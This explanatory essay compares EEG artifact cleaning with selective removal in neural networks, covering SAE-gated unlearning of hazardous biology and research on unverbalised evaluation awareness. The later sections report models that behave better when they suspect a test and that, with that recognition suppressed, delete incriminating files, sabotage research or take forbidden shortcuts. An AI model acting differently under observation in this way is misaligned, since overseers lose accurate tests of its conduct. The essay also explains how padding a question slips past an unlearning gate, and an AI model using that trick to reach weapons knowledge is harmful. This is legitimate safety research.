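### Targeted cleaning, step by step

Bailey's group maintains RELAX, a free automated pipeline for cleaning EEG that it introduced in 2023. Before it treats any component, RELAX discards bad electrodes and stretches with extreme voltages. The group has since added its targeted method, which works as follows:

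1. Find the eye components with two programs, ICLabel and icablinkmetrics. Bailey and colleagues use both because ICLabel sometimes mistakes a blink component for a brain component.
2. Mark the periods in which each eye component carries an artifact. These include the 400 milliseconds on either side of every blink's peak, and any stretch of at least 100 milliseconds in which the component strays unusually far from its median.
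3. Estimate the artifact with wavelets, using a threshold twice the software's default.
4. Subtract this estimate in full during the marked periods, and fade the subtraction out linearly over the 200 milliseconds before and after them.
5. Find muscle components from the way their power falls off with frequency, and filter out everything in them above 15 cycles per second. ERPs consist mostly of slower activity.
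6. Leave all other components alone, even those that ICLabel attributes to the heart or to a faulty electrode. Bailey and colleagues found a little ERP signal in these as well and know of no reliable way to separate it.

The fade in step 4 prevents false jumps in the cleaned voltage, but a condition with more blinks could still lose more brain signal. Each blink leads to at least 800 milliseconds of full subtraction and 400 of fading, so the method alters the eye component for up to 30% of the recording if someone blinks 15 times a minute.

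### What whole removal does between blinks

Bailey and colleagues measured the harm from removing whole components by using trials without eye artifacts. They discarded every trial with a blink within 400 milliseconds and every trial in which the eye components contributed more than 50 microvolts at the front of the head. A good method for removing eye artifacts should leave the remaining trials unchanged.

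The larger of their two datasets came from 63 people who pressed a button for one kind of stimulus ("Go") and held back for another ("No-go"). The team compared the brain's responses to the two between 315 and 500 milliseconds after the stimulus. At an electrode on the forehead, the responses differed by about 1 microvolt in the raw data and about 2 microvolts after whole removal of the eye components. The standardised effect size, which divides the average difference by how much it varies between people, rose from 0.627 to 1.051.

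Removing brain signal can enlarge a difference between brain responses if the signal removed was partly cancelling another. This couldn't happen in the two-electrode example earlier, where whole removal could only shrink a difference, because that example had a single brain source. Suppose two sources respond more strongly on No-go trials, one raising the forehead voltage by 2 microvolts and the other lowering it by 1. The raw difference is 1 microvolt. If the eye component has absorbed the source that lowers the voltage, subtracting the component leaves a difference of 2 microvolts.

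Bailey and colleagues think something like this happened. The No-go response comes from towards the front of the brain and reaches the forehead as a negative voltage, which ICA partly mixed into the eye components. The Go response arises further back, and removing those components hardly changed it. Removing whole components can therefore exaggerate a real difference, so a larger effect doesn't prove that the cleaning was better.

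Removing whole components distorted the second dataset in the opposite direction. The leaked signal had the same sign as the effect under study, and whole removal shrank the difference at the forehead. The data came from the word-pair experiment that Zhang and colleagues also analysed, though only 27 of the 40 people had enough blink-free trials for this test.

This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that removing blink components worked, because they measured the response near the top of the head, whereas Bailey and colleagues looked at an electrode just above the eyes. In the Go/No-go data, removing whole components made little difference even at an electrode slightly further back. The case for selective cleaning is therefore strongest for studies that need data from the front of the head or that combine all the electrodes.

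Some studies do combine them, for example to estimate where in the brain a response arises. In the Go/No-go data, whole removal shifted that estimate towards the back of the head, while targeted cleaning did not shift it significantly. Bailey and colleagues worry most about this shift when surgeons use EEG to locate the source of epileptic seizures. Whole removal also exaggerated how closely activity at the front and back of the head was linked. Targeted cleaning reduced that error but did not eliminate it, so they suggest discarding the periods with eye movements instead, if enough data remains.

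### How well targeted cleaning removes artifacts

A method that did nothing would score perfectly on blink-free trials, so Bailey and colleagues also measured how much artifact each method left. The table shows their results for the Go/No-go data. The error is the typical difference, in microvolts, between the average forehead response before and after cleaning, on blink-free Go trials. The blink ratio divides the size of the voltage around blinks by its size a second or more away, so a ratio of 1 suggests that no blink artifact remains. Raw data often have ratios above 3.

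| Method | Error on Go trials | Blink ratio | Trials with muscle activity, per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole removal | 1.587 | 1.152 | 4.0 |
| Whole removal with stricter labelling | 1.565 | 1.169 | 12.2 |
| Wavelet-enhanced ICA | 1.445 | 1.167 | 29.1 |
| Targeted cleaning | 0.399 | 1.044 | 1.4 |

Without muscle cleaning, the average person had 40 trials with muscle activity. The worst recording still had 99 such trials after whole components were removed and 16 after targeted cleaning.

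Stricter labelling hardly reduced the error. This weakens the advice to protect brain signal by removing only components that are clearly artifacts, since even an obvious blink component can contain brain signal. Wavelets alone did not help much either. Most of the improvement came from limiting when the subtraction was applied.

The word-pair data gave a similar result for brain signal. For related words, the error was 2.753 microvolts after removing whole components and 0.712 after targeted cleaning. For unrelated words, it was 2.905 and 0.386 microvolts, respectively. Targeted cleaning had no advantage on muscle activity in these data, leaving 0.8 contaminated trials per person compared with 0.6 after whole-component removal.

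The blink ratios overstate the advantage of targeted cleaning. Bailey and colleagues point out that their method shrinks blinks exactly as much as ordinary wavelet-enhanced ICA does. Its ratio is closer to 1 because it preserves more of the voltage between blinks, against which the ratio compares the blinks. The muscle measure also favours their method because it measures excess power at high frequencies, which the method filters out. Muscle activity below 15 cycles per second still passes through the filter.

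A more serious gap is that the tests of brain signal used only trials without blinks, so they show only that targeted cleaning does little harm when there is nothing to clean. It is still unknown how much of the brain's response survives cleaning during a blink, or how large any bias would be when people blink more in one condition. A researcher comparing conditions with different blink rates at an electrode far from the eyes could still reasonably prefer to remove the whole component.

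All these figures come from the 2024 preprint, whose abstract recommended targeted cleaning for EEG in general. The version that Bailey and colleagues published in *Clinical Neurophysiology* in 2025 draws the same conclusions, but its abstract limits the claim to data from the two tasks.

### Muscle activity spread across many components

Muscle activity is harder to isolate than a blink. A tense face contains many independent sources, often more than there are electrodes, and their pattern on the scalp changes as different muscles tighten. ICA then spreads the activity over many components that also carry brain signal, so removing them all would discard too much of that signal. Filtering out everything above 15 cycles per second is a crude alternative, because muscle activity extends below 10 and brain activity of interest reaches about 35.

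Tou, He and colleagues (2026), in *ICA-S^3^M*, separate the two within each component by how they behave over time. Their program describes brain activity as a sum of rhythms that fade and restart, and muscle activity as irregular noise with most of its power around 65 cycles per second. At each moment it calculates how well different mixtures of the two explain the component. A mixture in which muscle noise has variance $v$ relative to the brain rhythms gets the weight

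$$w = \frac{v}{v+1},$$

so equal amounts of each give 0.5. Averaging these weights by the probability of each mixture gives an artifact score between 0 and 1.

The program uses this score to find clean stretches of at least two seconds and learns that person's brain rhythms from them. It then uses this improved description in a second pass to split the component into a brain part and a muscle part. This lets it try to recover brain signal while the muscles are active, which a simple time window cannot do.

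To test this on real signals where the clean EEG was known, Tou and colleagues recorded 29 people at rest and while making faces. The researchers then added muscle activity from the face-making periods to clean resting EEG from the same person. At the front of the head, the artifact score averaged 0.40 during the added muscle activity and 0.10 outside it, so the program could detect when the contamination occurred. It also recovered the signal better than a neural network trained on other people's EEG, significantly so in 38 of 42 comparisons. The neural network sometimes added a brain rhythm that was not in the original recording.

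The absolute results are less impressive. Tou and colleagues measured error relative to the size of the true signal, so a flat line would score 1. During muscle activity, their program scored 0.997 at the front of the head and did better at the sides (0.717) and back (0.598). The abstract describes clean segments as "essentially untouched", which is hard to reconcile with a relative error there of between 0.52 and 0.58, even though the neural network did worse, at about 0.7.

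The study did not test ERPs, and a single person judged which components were clean. The method is also slow, taking about 25 minutes to process 54 seconds of EEG on a desktop computer. Tou and colleagues still began by removing whole components that ICLabel rated at least 80% likely to be blinks. They used selective cleaning only for muscle activity, where ICA's separation fails.

### Gating a removal in a language model

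For a neural network, the equivalent of a blink period is an input on which the unwanted part would do harm. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* relied on the selectivity of SAE features to identify such inputs. Whenever a chosen biology feature was active on a token, the method clamped it to a negative value, regardless of what the rest of the text was about. This static clamping can also damage answers to harmless questions.

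In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) add a gate that checks the whole input before anything is clamped. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, requires a set of texts containing the knowledge to remove and a set of ordinary texts. They used research papers related to biological weapons for the first set and Wikipedia articles for the second.

They first choose the features to clamp. Each feature gets a score on each set of texts, equal to its average squared activation. The square comes from a simplified model of what ablation does. Suppose that feature $j$ shifts the network's output by $f_j u_j$, where $u_j$ is a fixed vector, and that the output also contains random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Setting the feature to zero then moves the average output by $f_j u_j$. A standard measure of the difference between the two output distributions, the Kullback–Leibler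 divergence, comes to

$$\frac{\|u_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\,f_j^2.$$

The factor in front is unknown and varies between features, but dividing a feature's influence on the dangerous texts by its influence on the ordinary ones cancels it. Muhamed and colleagues keep the features with the highest ratios, the top 5% for biology, and from these select those that score highest on the dangerous texts.

In the model, a feature has the same effect on the output in every context. When Hoang and colleagues removed single features, they found that the effect varied with context, so the score is a rough guide to a feature's influence.

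The gate then counts how many tokens in an input activate at least one of the chosen features. For an input $x$ of $T$ tokens,

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\text{number of tokens with a chosen feature active}}{T}.$$

If $\rho(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the method sets every chosen feature to a large negative value on every token of the input. Otherwise it changes nothing. Muhamed and colleagues set $\tau$ so that about 5% of the ordinary texts trigger the gate.

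Suppose the threshold is 0.10. If the chosen features are active on three tokens of a 20-token question, $\rho$ is 0.15, which triggers the clamp. If they are active on only one token, $\rho$ is 0.05 and the question passes through unchanged, whereas static clamping would have altered it.

### What the gating theorem proves

Muhamed and colleagues also prove that gating can be strictly better than static clamping with the same features. Gating is better if some threshold lets it intervene on fewer harmless inputs than static clamping does and on just as many dangerous ones.

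Static clamping acts on any input in which at least one chosen feature is active, that is, when $\rho(x) > 0$. The gate acts only when $\rho(x) > \tau$. Since $\tau$ is never negative, every input that triggers the gate would also trigger static clamping, so the gate never acts on more harmless inputs than static clamping does. It acts on the same dangerous inputs as long as none of them has $0 < \rho(x) \le \tau$.

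The theorem assumes that a suitable threshold exists, but doesn't show that one does for any real kind of knowledge. It also covers only how many inputs the method changes, not how much it changes them. Static clamping alters a feature only on tokens where it is active, while the gated method, once triggered, forces all the chosen features to a negative value on all tokens. If a harmless question triggers the gate by mistake, the gated method may therefore damage the answer more than static clamping would.

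A separate result is that testing $\rho$ catches at least as many dangerous inputs as any other test with the same rate of false alarms, provided that inputs with a higher $\rho$ are always more likely to be dangerous. This too is an assumption about the data, and Muhamed and colleagues support it with a plot in which $\rho$ separates hazardous biology questions from general-knowledge questions.

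### Results on hazardous biology

The main test used Gemma-2-2b-it, a version of Gemma-2-2B tuned for conversation, and multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. The comparison included static clamping and RMU, which fine-tunes the model's weights so that its activations become random on dangerous text and stay the same on ordinary text. For each method, Muhamed and colleagues report the setting that removed the largest amount of hazardous knowledge while keeping at least 99% of the original accuracy on general knowledge.

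| Method | Hazardous biology | General knowledge | Human ageing questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static clamping | 59.22% | 99.03% | 96.47% |
| RMU | 50.00% | 99.47% | 98.81% |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.64% | 99.34% | 97.62% |

Random guessing would give 25%, so the gated method came close to removing the model's ability to answer these questions. It reduced general knowledge about as much as the other two methods did.

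The unedited model scores 100% in every column because Muhamed and colleagues kept only questions that it answered correctly in all 24 answer orders. This left 522 of 1,273 hazardous questions and 305 on general knowledge. The filter removes lucky guesses, but it probably also makes the edits look safer, since knowledge that produces the right answer in every order may be harder to disturb than partial knowledge.

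The general-knowledge questions covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing. Human ageing, the closest of these to biology, was the only subject in which the gated method lost any accuracy. The questions did not cover ordinary biology, where a gate is most likely to make mistakes. The threshold came from Wikipedia articles on all kinds of subjects, so the test mostly shows that the gate can separate hazardous biology from history, which is easier than separating it from a student's biology homework.

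The gated method's advantage over static clamping may not come from the gate alone. The two methods also choose features differently, and the gated one clamps many more tokens once it triggers. A fair test of the gate would use the same features and the same clamping in both methods and change only the condition that triggers the clamping.

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* tested conditional clamping on all the questions, without the filter. When any of ten features linked to hazardous biology rises above a small threshold, its most effective method clamps a different feature, one associated with refusing requests, to a strongly negative value. Accuracy fell from 58.6% to 27.2% on hazardous biology and from 57.1% to 53.5% on general knowledge. Since guessing gives 25%, the second drop is more than a tenth of the model's general accuracy above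 chance. In the same study, RMU did not reduce general accuracy, though it left hazardous accuracy somewhat higher, at 31.5%.

This gate is much easier to trigger because one active feature is enough, which could explain the greater damage. The two studies also used different model versions, layers and questions, so we can't tell from their scores which gate is better. But the scores do show that making a clamp conditional is not enough by itself to preserve general knowledge.

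The method is also an odd form of selective cleaning, because it leaves the biology features unchanged and uses them only as a trigger. When the researchers added an optimised string of characters to a question to try to break the edit, the model produced gibberish. Its low score on hazardous questions may therefore mean that the clamp disrupts its answers without removing the knowledge.

### When the gate misses

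Missing an artifact in EEG usually does limited harm. If the program fails to detect a small eye movement, some extra voltage stays in the recording, and averaging over many trials reduces it unless the movements coincide with the stimuli. But if a gate in a language model fails to detect a dangerous question, the edit subtracts nothing and the original network answers it.

The score of 29.64% gives a rough idea of how often this might have happened. Suppose that the model guesses whenever the gate triggers, and answers correctly whenever it does not. If the gate misses a share $q$ of the questions, the accuracy is

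$$0.25\,(1-q) + q.$$

This equals 0.2964 when $q$ is about 6%, or roughly 32 of the 522 questions. The true number could differ, because a clamped model may do better or worse than guessing. But even a small share of misses matters when the person asking can rephrase a question until it gets through.

One way to do that follows from the definition of $\rho$. In the example above, the dangerous question had three active tokens out of 20. Adding 20 tokens of unrelated text that activate none of the chosen features lowers $\rho$ from 0.15 to 0.075, below the threshold of 0.10, so the gate stays closed. A developer could defend against this by applying the test to short stretches of text, but then a few harmless tokens could trigger the clamp more easily.

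*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* points out that anyone who has the model's weights can easily avoid the gate by deleting the code that applies the clamp. Gated removal therefore suits a model that its developer runs on its own servers far better than one that people can download.

### Retraining against selected features

Some researchers use features to decide what to change, and then change the weights. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) did this with robots that sometimes act as if they had done something they had not. For example, a robot closes its gripper in empty air, moves its arm to the destination and opens the gripper as if to put an object down.

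Lee and colleagues sorted recorded attempts into successes without such an error, failures with one and failures for other reasons. For each feature, they took its peak activation during each attempt and averaged this within the three groups, treating different regions of the camera image separately. They then combined several comparisons between the groups into one score. Written out in full, it is

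$$2.5\,H - 1.5\,S - N,$$

where $H$ is the average for failures with the error, $S$ for clean successes and $N$ for other failures. Including $N$ matters, because a feature that is active in every kind of failure gets a lower score than one specific to this error.

The team then retrained the robot's network to lower the highest-scoring features during failures that showed the error, and to raise features linked to success during clean successes. The selectivity comes from the choice of features and training examples, and the finished network doesn't need an SAE or a gate.

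Across two robot models, in simulation and on a real arm, the rate of these errors fell by an average of 21.7 percentage points and task success rose by 22.1. The robots succeeded in 89% of the cases they had handled correctly before. On those averages, a robot that succeeded in 100 of 200 attempts would now succeed in about 144, but fail in 11 of the original 100.

Retraining doesn't rely on a gate that can miss an input or on separate code that someone can delete. But the main advantage of gating is that inputs that don't trigger the gate get exactly the same answers as before. Retraining loses this advantage because the new weights apply to every input, including those the robot already handled well.

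## The case for leaving the signal in place and removing it only as a test

Whole removal, gated removal and retraining all give up some wanted signal to get rid of unwanted signal. Some researchers doubt that this is worth doing, so they leave the suspect part in place or remove it only long enough to see what changes.

### When cleaning makes no difference in EEG

Arnaud Delorme, one of the creators of EEGLAB, argued for minimal cleaning in *EEG is better left alone* (2023). He judged each cleaning step by the percentage of electrodes that showed a significant difference between two experimental conditions in a 100-millisecond window. Voltage from a brain source spreads widely across the scalp, so without noise most electrodes should show the difference. In three public collections of EEG data, only filtering out slow drifts and repairing bad electrodes helped. Automatically removing eye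 and muscle components did not reliably raise the percentage, and the benefit of discarding bad trials did not outweigh the loss of data.

This measure counts every significant difference between conditions, whatever its source. If people blink more in one condition, the blinks make the conditions differ at many electrodes. Removing the blinks lowers the score, even though the result becomes more accurate.

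Kang, Chen and Wallraven (2024), in *I see artifacts*, studied decoders, classifiers that learn to tell from EEG what a person was seeing, remembering or imagining. They split each recording into components with two versions of ICA, then kept all the components, removed those that ICLabel marked as artifacts, or removed those that another classifier, MARA, marked. They trained three kinds of neural network on the results for each of three tasks, which involved imagined movement, long-term memory and visual memory. Removing components brought at most a minor, inconsistent benefit. They accept that removal helps conventional analyses, but question whether it justifies the computing time when a neural network will decode the data.

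The two-electrode example shows why a decoder may not need the cleaning. The frontal electrode records $\text{eye} + 0.5\,\text{brain}$ and the rear one records $0.2\,\text{eye} + \text{brain}$. A decoder can subtract a fifth of the frontal voltage from the rear voltage, which leaves $0.9\,\text{brain}$. It can also subtract half of the rear voltage from the frontal voltage, which leaves $0.9\,\text{eye}$. Training for accuracy favours whichever combination better predicts the condition.

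In *Assessing the impact of artifact correction and artifact rejection*, Zhang and Luck (2025) tested only whether cleaning EEG data improves decoding by reducing noise. They decoded seven well-known ERPs from 40 students. They also used three harder datasets, in which the decoder had to identify one of 12 or 16 orientations of a teardrop shape or, in one dataset, one of 16 locations. Removing blinks with ICA and discarding trials with other large artifacts did not improve accuracy in the vast majority of cases. They still advise caution about skipping the correction, which may still be essential because blinks that differ between conditions can inflate a decoder's accuracy.

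Suppose again that people blink on 40% of trials in one condition and 20% in the other. A decoder that guesses the first condition whenever it detects a blink, and the second otherwise, is right on 40% of trials in the first condition and 80% in the second. If the conditions are equally common, it scores 60% without using any brain signal.

A researcher can check whether a decoder relies on blinks by training it with and without the blink component. If accuracy falls without the component, the decoder was probably relying on it. The fall alone doesn't show whether the decoder was using the blinks or brain signal that had leaked into the component.

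### Reading the signal before deciding what to do with it

In a neural network, a suspect signal can help to explain why the model behaved as it did. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a way at Anthropic to turn such signals into readable text. They train two copies of a language model together. One receives an activation $h$ and writes a short description $z$. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error

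$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2,$$

where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. A description that omits something important makes the activation harder to rebuild, so training favours informative descriptions. Nothing in the formula requires them to be readable, so the team first taught both copies using ordinary text summaries. The finished versions recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

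The method helped explain a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language well before the answer began, as if the user were a native speaker of it. This led the team to training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. Subtracting a "Russian" direction might have stopped the Russian answers, but the faulty examples would have stayed in the training data.

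For safety testing, an important signal of this kind is the model's recognition of a test, which developers usually measure by searching its written reasoning for remarks about tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned a test unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. Written reasoning may become even less informative, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks the model among the most capable it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning.

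Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for cases where Opus 4.6 recognized a test without saying so. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to retire it and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

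To measure how common this was, the team took 50 random tokens from each transcript. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if an automated grader found a reference to a test in any of the 50 descriptions. More than 5% of transcripts showed it on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both conversations about designing evaluations.

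The method flags a transcript if any one of 50 descriptions refers to a test, which makes it sensitive to mistakes. If one description in a thousand wrongly referred to a test, and the errors were independent, the method would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. The descriptions also often contain invented details. On the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model openly expressed, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

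Nobody can directly observe whether the model thinks it is being tested, so the team checked their measure by changing things that should affect that belief. Steering Opus 4.6 towards recognising a test raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering it away lowered the rate on all six. Rewriting the prompts to seem more realistic did not raise the rate in any of 11 evaluations, though several of the decreases were too small to distinguish from noise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure to compare tests, and do not treat a rate of 20% as a 20% belief.

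Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, to put the sign § in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without mentioning the subject in its reasoning. They then used three other reading methods to predict the sign from activations computed before it appeared. The best version of each method had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts, where 0.5 is guessing. Natural language autoencoders were not among the three. The results suggest that a developer who finds no recognition with a probe should not conclude that there is none.

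### Suppressing recognition to see what it does

Reading a signal can show that it is present, but not how much it affects behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that in all six models it examined, the strength of the signal hardly predicted which prompts would lead the model to mention a test, with a rank correlation that never exceeded 0.19. But it also found that adding the same direction to the activations of four models increased remarks about tests.

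An experiment that suppresses the signal addresses the question directly. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate $m_1$ when it recognises a test and $m_0$ when it does not, and that it recognises a share $a$ of the tests. The developer then observes

$$a\,m_1 + (1-a)\,m_0.$$

In ordinary use the model should seldom think it is being tested, so the rate that matters is close to $m_0$. Suppressing this recognition should bring $a$ close to zero and let the test measure $m_0$. This works only if the suppression is thorough and changes nothing else that affects the behaviour.

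Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tried this on a model they had trained to behave differently under test. They first trained it on documents stating that it writes Python type hints during evaluations but not in ordinary use. Type hints note what kind of data each variable in a program holds. Other documents stated that a certain cue always means a test. They then trained the model further to write type hints in test settings. The finished model wrote them more often under test than in ordinary use.

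To suppress the difference, Hua and colleagues added a steering vector built from the original model, before any of this training. One of their directions, which later studies reuse, comes from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair announces a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The vector is the average difference between the resulting activations:

$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\bigl(h(\text{user}_i) - h(\text{evaluator}_i)\bigr).$$

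With steering, the trained model behaved as it would in ordinary use, even when the cue was present. This is encouraging for developers because a model that has learned to treat tests differently may also represent them differently, and a vector from an earlier version could avoid that problem. However, the researchers deliberately gave the model a harmless habit, using type hints, and a tendency that arises in normal training may be harder to suppress.

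When Donnelly and colleagues steered their own model with the 16-pair direction, the share of answers with the § sign fell from 14.8% to 0.9% on a set of real user conversations, but only from 99.7% to 90.6% on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam. Suppression was least complete where recognition was strongest, which is where a developer would most need it. Stating in the prompt that this was not an evaluation worked better, cutting the share to below 1% on every set of prompts in the comparison, though a model could disbelieve such a statement.

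### The tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report for that model, describes the same kind of experiment on a commercial system. Anthropic chose 14 directions that might help the model recognize a test. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. Anthropic then steered the model away from each direction and repeated several safety tests.

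One test used 100 invented scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in more than 80% of them and never misbehaved. Steering against any of the 14 directions significantly reduced such remarks. Suppressing some directions also made the model misbehave, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten random SAE features caused no misbehaviour, but this control matched only the strength of the chosen features, not the four prompt-pair directions.

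In one scenario, the model's emails revealed that it had broken company rules, and it could delete the incriminating files unnoticed. The unmodified model refused, without mentioning a test. When one direction was suppressed, the model deleted the files. Recognizing the test may therefore have influenced the first answer without appearing in the text. But the steered model also skipped the usual discussion of whether to delete the files, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may simply have damaged its reasoning.

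The effect of suppression varied between tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the unmodified model always mentioned a test and never misbehaved, but with suppression it misbehaved in a few percent. In scenarios about financial crime, it never misbehaved, even with suppression. Without any suppression, the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11% of the invented scenarios and more than 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that it also behaved better than Sonnet 4 for other reasons.

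Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5. Suppression again reduced remarks about tests but had little effect on misbehaviour. This may be because Opus 4.5, unlike Sonnet 4.5, had not trained on artificial scenarios that resembled the tests, and so may have learned a weaker link between recognising a test and behaving well.

### Why suppression can push behaviour either way

In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) tested three open-weight reasoning models. They trained a probe on passages of written reasoning, some of which mentioned a possible test. They then found the 800 rows in each model's weights that were most similar to the probe's direction for test awareness. Subtracting a multiple of that direction from each row weakened the awareness, and adding it had the opposite effect. This edit changes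 the weights, but a researcher can undo it by restoring the original copy.

Suppression removed most remarks about tests. On prompts written to elicit them, the rate fell from 17.7% to 0.8% in QwQ-32B, from 22.9% to 6.2% in Qwen3-32B, and from 11.7% to 0.9% in Distill-Qwen. The researchers then gave each model 150 harmful tasks, such as forging an academic transcript. Each task came in two versions, one naming a real institution and the other an obviously invented one, such as "Test University". The table shows how often the models carried out the task.

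| Model | Institution | Unedited | Awareness suppressed | Awareness strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Real | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| QwQ-32B | Invented | 69.7% | 53.0% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Real | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Invented | 37.5% | 68.0% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen | Real | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |
| Distill-Qwen | Invented | 20.8% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

Suppression made Qwen3 much more willing to do harm and the other two models less willing. A model may refuse a harmful request because it suspects its ethics are being tested, or comply because it thinks nothing real is at stake. An ordinary safety test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is.

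The Qwen3 result is hard to interpret, because strengthening awareness also raised compliance slightly. If awareness alone were reducing compliance, strengthening it should have lowered compliance further. The suppressing edit could also be up to five times as strong as the strengthening one, so some of the increase in compliance under suppression may come from general damage to the model. Abdelnabi and Salem found no significant change in compliance on two other sets of harmful prompts, which were requests for text rather than for an action.

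*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) shows how much can depend on the chosen direction, because two of its steering vectors both controlled how often a model mentioned a test but had quite different effects on what it did. The study tested nine ways of building a vector on Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model. Four came from Anthropic's system cards, and of these only the contrast between fictional and real scenarios worked on Kimi. That vector changed the model's harmfulness along with its awareness. The same contrast was among the most effective at producing bad behaviour in Anthropic's longer, multi-turn audits of Sonnet 4.5, so awareness may not account for all of that effect. A new vector designed for the study could raise or lower Kimi's awareness, but it reduced harm at every strength.

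The study also used a model trained to behave differently when tested, and separated the direction for recognising a test from the direction for choosing an action. Steering along the recognition direction increased the model's test behaviour without a proportional increase in its remarks about tests. Counting those remarks is therefore a poor way to check whether suppression has worked.

Suppression can also produce a reassuring result. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* steered two models away from recognising tests, and neither showed more self-preservation afterwards, so there was no sign that test recognition had been masking it. The study could not settle this for Claude Haiku 4.5, which showed little self-preservation but mentioned tests more often than any other model in the sample.

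By late 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its models showed more awareness of being tested. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with access to the model's internals reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that recognizing a test had apparently shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

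As cheema points out, the card gives little or no estimate of how this recognition changes the model's behaviour. The 43% does not show whether the choices were better or worse than they would have been without the recognition. A suppression test could help answer that, as it did for Sonnet 4.5.

### If the signal stays, it goes on acting

A blink left in an EEG recording cannot affect the brain activity around it, but recognition left in a network can keep distorting every test that the developer doesn't repeat with recognition suppressed.

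A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests how large the distortion could be. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% after peralice added a line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls it tentative.

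Suppose that 34% is the rate when Fable 5.2 does not recognise a test and 7% the rate when it does. If it recognised 80% of a developer's tests, the developer would observe

$$0.8 \times 7\% + 0.2 \times 34\% = 12.4\%,$$

little more than a third of the rate in ordinary use.

Removing the recognition permanently would make the test more accurate but would not make the model safer. Fable 5.2 would still take the shortcut 34% of the time in ordinary use. It might behave worse, because a model that sometimes mistakes a real situation for a test would lose a reason to behave well. Suppressing the recognition temporarily gives the developer the same information without that risk.

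This argument does not apply to knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The harm happens in ordinary use, when a user asks for that knowledge, so removing it only during a test protects nobody. The developer could leave the knowledge in place and add a gate that blocks the answer whenever the features that signal the knowledge become active, but the gate can miss some cases.

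## The case for training networks so that unwanted parts can be removed cleanly

Gates, clamps and projections work on a finished network, whose features may overlap in ways nobody chose. A developer who trains a network can instead decide in advance where the unwanted knowledge will be stored, and delete that part after training.

### Electrodes near the eyes

EEG researchers can get a little of this separation by placing extra electrodes near the eyes, as Jung and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues did. These electrodes record mostly eye activity, so researchers can subtract a scaled copy of that signal from each scalp recording without using ICA.

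But the brain's voltage reaches the eye electrode too. Suppose that in the two-electrode example a third electrode near the eye records $\text{eye} + 0.1\,\text{brain}$. The frontal electrode records $\text{eye} + 0.5\,\text{brain}$, so subtracting the eye electrode's recording leaves $0.4\,\text{brain}$. This is the same 20% loss as when brain signal leaked into the ICA component. The extra electrode makes the artifact easier to identify, but it can't stop the two sources from mixing. A network's developer, by contrast, can choose which parts of the network learn from which data.

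### How gradient routing works

A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each text $z$, training measures the prediction error, called the loss $L(z)$, and calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. Each parameter then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, so ordinarily every text can update every parameter.

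Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying the gradient by a mask that depends on the text. In the simplest form, parameter $\theta_k$ changes by

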